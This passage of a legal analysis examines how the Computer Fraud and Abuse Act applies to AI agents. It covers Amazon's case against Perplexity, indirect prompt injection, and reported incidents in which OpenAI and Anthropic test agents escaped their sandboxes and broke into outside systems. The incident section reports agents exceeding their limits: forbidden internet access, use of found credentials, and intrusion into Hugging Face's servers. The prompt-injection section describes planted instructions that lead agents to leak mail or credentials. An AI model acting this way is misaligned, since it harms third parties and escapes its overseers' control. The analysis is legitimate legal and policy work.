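- whether Perplexity had authorization, and whose permission would have supplied it;
- whether Amazon's spending counts as loss under the CFAA;
- whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site;
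- whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, including in tort.

The panel added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Those terms matter more once the user counts as the person accessing the site. A term that forbids AI agents, like a ban on jailbreaking, probably doesn't close a gate to customers who ignore it, so Amazon would have to rely on its contract against customers who were trying to buy something.

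On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's argument that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". Amazon also argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, and that its opinion should not "occupy the field" where there was so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

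The lawsuit continued because the appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation would be most damaging if it concerned which computers contacted Amazon, because the panel's decision depends on Perplexity's servers not having done so.

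Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the assistant could use stored passwords without seeing them. Constantin observes that in both disputes Amazon was now relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

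### Whose permission counts

If a later court finds that a developer accessed a website, it will have to decide whether the user's permission was enough. *Power Ventures* is the closest precedent, and it favours website owners. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then goes to the bank carrying a shotgun. The friend can allow the visitor to open the box, but the bank can still throw them out. Power's users arguably gave it enough permission at first, but Facebook revoked that permission with its letter.

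On that approach, Amazon would have a strong case. It told Perplexity more than once to stay out, and the accounts it was protecting were behind a password, unlike the public profiles in *hiQ*. Perplexity's best response is that *Van Buren* came later and left open whether anything other than a technical barrier can close a gate. The Ninth Circuit has treated *Power Ventures* as good law since *Van Buren*, but the Supreme Court has not considered it.

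Kerr's authentication test supports the opposite conclusion because it treats a user's agent as authorized. A friend who logs in at a user's request to print a boarding pass is acting as the user's agent, but loses that authorization by going on to read the user's messages out of curiosity. Perplexity would therefore be authorized while it buys the printer paper, but not if it also used the open account to gather Amazon's data for its own purposes.

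The two approaches conflict most directly when a website bans the agent but leaves the user's account open, as Amazon did. Under *Power Ventures*, the ban ends the agent's authorization. Kerr's test implies that the user's permission is decisive, in which case the website would have to withdraw permission from the user.

Kerr's approach is also in slight tension with *Van Buren*. A court must ask whom the agent was working for, which makes something close to purpose relevant again. One answer is that the court asks this to identify who is using the login, which it must know before it can decide whether the gate is open to them.

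A piece in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest proposes a presumption of authorization. It would help most where a website has no stated policy on AI agents. In a case like Amazon's, the outcome would depend on what the website must do to overcome the presumption. If a clear letter is enough, the result is the same as in *Power Ventures*. If the website must close the user's account, the result is much closer to Kerr's.

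Ohm wants a cease-and-desist letter to rest on a separate legal ground. Amazon could offer its Conditions of Use as that ground. Amazon's customers agreed to those conditions, but it is less clear that Perplexity did.

Amazon's technical block may not add much to its case. A user-agent string does not authenticate anyone, because any browser can send any text as its string. Kerr would therefore probably regard a block based on it as a speed bump. A court following *Power Ventures* would give more weight to Perplexity's evasion of the block, if Amazon can prove it, as evidence that Perplexity knew it was unwelcome.

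### The same agent on the developer's servers

Suppose the user instead gives the developer their Amazon password, and the agent logs in from a browser on the developer's own servers to order the same printer paper through the same account. No court in these cases has ruled on an AI agent that works this way, so the likely result must be inferred from the decisions above.

The developer's computers now contact Amazon directly, so the fact Perplexity relied on most is absent. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises operators of AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools use.

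A developer that supplies both the machine and the decisions about which links to click looks much more like Power than like a cloud company, which supplies only the machine. In the Ninth Circuit, the developer would probably be accessing Amazon without authorization if it continued after a clear letter telling it to stop. It could still argue that the user is the one accessing Amazon, from what amounts to a rented computer, since no one thinks a cloud company accesses every website its customers visit from rented machines. Under Kerr's test, the developer would be authorized even after the letter, provided that it did only what the user had asked.

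It seems odd that moving a browser from one computer to another could turn a lawful purchase into a federal offence. The distinction has some basis, because a developer that holds thousands of passwords on its own servers creates a security risk that a browser on one person's laptop does not. But that risk depends on how the developer stores passwords, and the gates test doesn't measure it.

Website owners might also try to hold a developer responsible for someone else's access. In *Ryanair v. Booking*, the airline accused Booking.com of getting outside companies to enter the login-protected part of Ryanair's website. The Delaware court accepted that a company can be liable under the CFAA for inducing others to gain unauthorized access, and in 2024 a jury found against Booking.com. Amazon would find it hard to use this theory against Perplexity, because it would first have to show that someone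 else's access was unauthorized, and the obvious candidates are customers using their own accounts.

The judge set the Ryanair verdict aside in January 2025 because the airline had not proved the required $5,000 in losses. Amazon could face the same problem even against an agent that connects from its developer's servers. Judge Chesney accepted the cost of building tools to detect and block Comet as a loss, but the Ninth Circuit did not review that finding. Perplexity can argue that money spent keeping out future visitors is not a cost of responding to an offence.

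## Break-ins that no person directed: planted instructions and autonomous agents

Somebody had asked Comet to buy the printer paper from Amazon, regardless of who counted as accessing the store. Section 1030(a)(2) punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission, and in ordinary hacking the person who intends the access also carries it out. AI agents can separate the intent from the access. An attacker can plant an instruction that makes someone else's agent hand over information, without the attacker entering the system that holds it. A company testing its own model can also discover that the model has entered a stranger's computer, although nobody at the company wanted it to.

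### Planted instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy their inbox. One message, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address. The agent treats it as if it came from the user and forwards the mail. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Unlike a jailbreaker, the attacker is not the model's user and may never open the model.

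Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* lists examples that security researchers have documented, including hidden instructions for agents to leak credentials, send $5,000 through PayPal or delete backups. Khanna argues that *Van Buren* leaves a gap here because nobody went through a closed gate and the agent has no intent that could satisfy the statute. The attacker wrote only in their own email or web page, which the agent was free to read, and the agent opened the mailbox with its user's permission.

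*Van Buren* didn't create most of this gap. The government's broader reading, which the Court rejected, would have covered people who misused access they had, but the attacker had no access to misuse. On either reading, a prosecutor must first show that the attacker accessed the mailbox.

Albert and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. One treats the user, or the model, as a conduit, so that the agent's entry counts as the attacker's own. The remaining elements of the offense are then easy to prove, because the mailbox is closed to strangers and the attacker wanted its contents. A general federal criminal provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), supports this approach by letting prosecutors treat someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had performed it, even when the go-between is innocent.

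The act is hard to characterise. A prosecutor would describe it as a stranger opening a private mailbox. The defence would say that the user's own agent forwarded mail it had permission to open, which is no offence whoever suggested it. Comparisons with older tricks support both sides. A caller who poses as the boss and persuades an employee to email a customer list has committed fraud, but hasn't obviously accessed the company's computer. Someone who sends an attachment that installs spyware would find it much harder to deny accessing the computer. A planted instruction is like the spyware because a machine acts on the attacker's input, and like the phone call because it uses access the victim had already granted.

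The attacker could cite the Ninth Circuit's Perplexity decision, since Perplexity had also only sent instructions to software on someone else's computer. But Comet's user wanted the software to follow Perplexity's instructions, while the mailbox owner did not want it to follow the attacker's.

The other route is (a)(5)(A), the transmission offence, which doesn't require access. Khanna doubts whether ordinary sentences count as a "program, information, code, or command", and whether the attacker causes the transmission when an agent decides what to do next. The first doubt seems weak, since "information" easily covers ordinary sentences. The second is not much stronger when the agent did exactly what the attacker planned.

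Proving damage is a bigger obstacle. The attacker has copied the mail but not altered it, so there is probably no damage, as with a leaked system prompt. The statutory definition of damage doesn't cover lost money either. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), an early paper on attacks that fool AI systems, is therefore wrong to suggest that prosecutors who treat a doctored image as transmitted code could count a bank's resulting financial loss as the damage.

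The transmission offence therefore fits an instruction to delete backups much better than one to copy mail or send a payment. Wire fraud charges may cover the payment. For the copied mail, a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the conduit argument or persuade a court that hijacking the agent impaired the agent's own integrity.

### What the laboratories reported

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. The test asks a model to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks reached the internet from their sandboxes and looked for solutions there, including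 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset.

OpenAI had seen warning signs earlier. The June 27 alert in the table comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the other entries come from OpenAI's account.

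| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; the security team opens an incident and removes exposed credentials |
| July 8 | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service; agents regain internet access |
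| July 10–12 | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials online and break into the company's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it tells Hugging Face and then the public |

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Two of the organizations had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's count later rose to four, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology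 Review*.

The gates test is easy to apply to these facts because Hugging Face had closed its servers to OpenAI, and finding other people's credentials on the internet doesn't give anyone permission to use them. It is harder to decide whose access it was and whether anyone intended it.

### The laboratory as the user of its own tool

The first of those questions is fairly simple under the Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is a tool used by some person. Perplexity could argue that its customer was the one shopping, but OpenAI had no such customer. It built the models, set the task and ran the test itself, so if any person accessed Hugging Face, it was OpenAI.

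The same view makes intent harder to prove. At a Senate hearing in September, Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would produce something like a criminal indictment, complete with a confession. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and agrees that a human who did the same things would almost certainly face charges.

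Ohm's substitution conveys how serious the conduct was, but it also changes the legal position. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job, partly because the law attributes the employee's intent to the company, but a tool has no intent to attribute. One of the OpenAI agents wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Those words would be damning if an employee had written them, but as a tool's output they don't show what anyone at OpenAI meant to happen.

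The companies' likely defence is that nobody chose the target. OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Anthropic's position is stronger if its staff believed the models could not reach any outside computer. The Justice Department's manual also tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized". Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under current law.

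This defence has limits, because prosecutors don't have to prove that a defendant chose a particular victim. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet, and he didn't pick out each computer it entered. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that the government had to prove that he intended unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that some people have asked why the laboratories are any different. The difference is that Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its models to attack software inside the sandbox.

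Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three cases: a user tells an agent to hack, a user gives an agent a broad goal, and an agent does something nobody anticipated. OpenAI's test doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because OpenAI asked its models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The law firm thinks intent would be much easier to prove if an operator had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly plead ignorance of what its models might do.

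Alston & Bird also raises wilful blindness, a doctrine under which courts can treat people as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided learning. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court limited it to people who believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps not to confirm it. OpenAI's account describes something closer to poor communication. One team saw the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand its importance.

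Knowing that a model can hack is also different from intending it to hack someone. The case for intent would be stronger if a laboratory kept running the same test behind the same barriers after seeing its models escape each time. At some point, a jury could reasonably conclude that the laboratory had accepted the break-ins as part of the test.

### Recklessness and the Porsche case

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, focus instead on (a)(5)(B), which covers recklessly causing damage. They argue that a company could be reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately turns off safeguards and leaves some connection to the internet. Given the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, that plausibly describes what OpenAI did.

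However, the recklessness standard in (a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage. The unauthorized access must still be intentional, so the theory has the same difficulty as before. The damage is also uncertain, because prosecutors would have to identify something the agents altered or made unavailable on Hugging Face's servers.

Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says in the Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is stricter than the usual meaning of recklessness, which is consciously ignoring a serious risk. Even under the usual meaning, prosecutors would still have to prove the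 access element.

For comparison, Cohen and colleagues cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. Porsche had allegedly accessed a vehicle's system through a remote software update and caused damage it had not intended. The ruling helps a plaintiff who can show deliberate entry followed by accidental harm. But Porsche meant to send its update to the car, whereas nobody at OpenAI meant to send anything to Hugging Face. The court also decided only whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether Porsche was liable.

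A civil suit under § 1030(g) would be somewhat easier than a prosecution. Hugging Face could probably show $5,000 in investigation costs, and it would not have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. It would still have to prove a violation of the statute, including intentional access. According to *Media Monitor*, Hugging Face has chosen not to sue.

### What the authorities have done so far

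Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order predates the July break-ins and, as Alston & Bird points out, does not expand the statute.

The FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by late September, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Kash Patel, the bureau's director, told Congress that people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act" should be pursued, which would leave out the laboratories. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's attorney general had opened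 an inquiry into OpenAI, but that prosecutors had filed no charges by October 13.

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, even under state AI laws. *Media Monitor* reports that California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose only "critical safety incidents", such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Some deceptive behaviour by a model also counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

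### Negligence, the FTC and new laws

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. A plaintiff would have to show that a laboratory failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts consider negligence the most likely basis for a civil suit. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is much stronger as an argument for negligence than for intent, because each break-in makes the next more foreseeable. The earlier alerts at OpenAI would also be directly relevant.

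According to Alston & Bird, a recent California law generally prevents a company from avoiding civil liability solely by arguing that its AI system acted autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove that the company was at fault, and the law does not affect federal criminal charges.

Some of the experts Johnson interviewed suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat break-ins by agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice. Khanna makes a related proposal to require companies that deploy agents to take reasonable precautions against planted instructions. He cites the FTC's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, whose website was vulnerable to SQL injection. The settlement is a limited precedent because the FTC accused Guess of making false claims about its security, and no court decided whether the company had a more general duty to prevent such attacks.

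Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two of several bills before Congress. One, from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards to help companies identify agents on their networks. The other, from Senator Mark Warner, would have the FTC create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. These bills might prevent some break-ins, but they don't determine who is liable for break-ins that still happen.

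On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The Chinese-language article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the CFAA to cover an operator who knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. It would also cover a developer who fails to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

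The bill's rule for developers would largely remove the problem of intent, but it would do so by attaching criminal penalties to "should have known," which is a negligence standard. Every leading laboratory already knows that its models can hack, so a developer's guilt would depend almost entirely on what a jury considered reasonable precautions. Bailey is more generally wary of amending the CFAA for agents because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology.

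Khanna would also amend the CFAA to cover planted instructions, by extending "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an authorized system act outside its user's objectives. That would cover the stolen mail, but a court would have to determine the user's objectives, a kind of inquiry into purpose that *Van Buren* rejected. Congress would also need to specify that the offender is the person who planted the instruction. Otherwise the wording might apply most naturally to the user, whose agent did the accessing.
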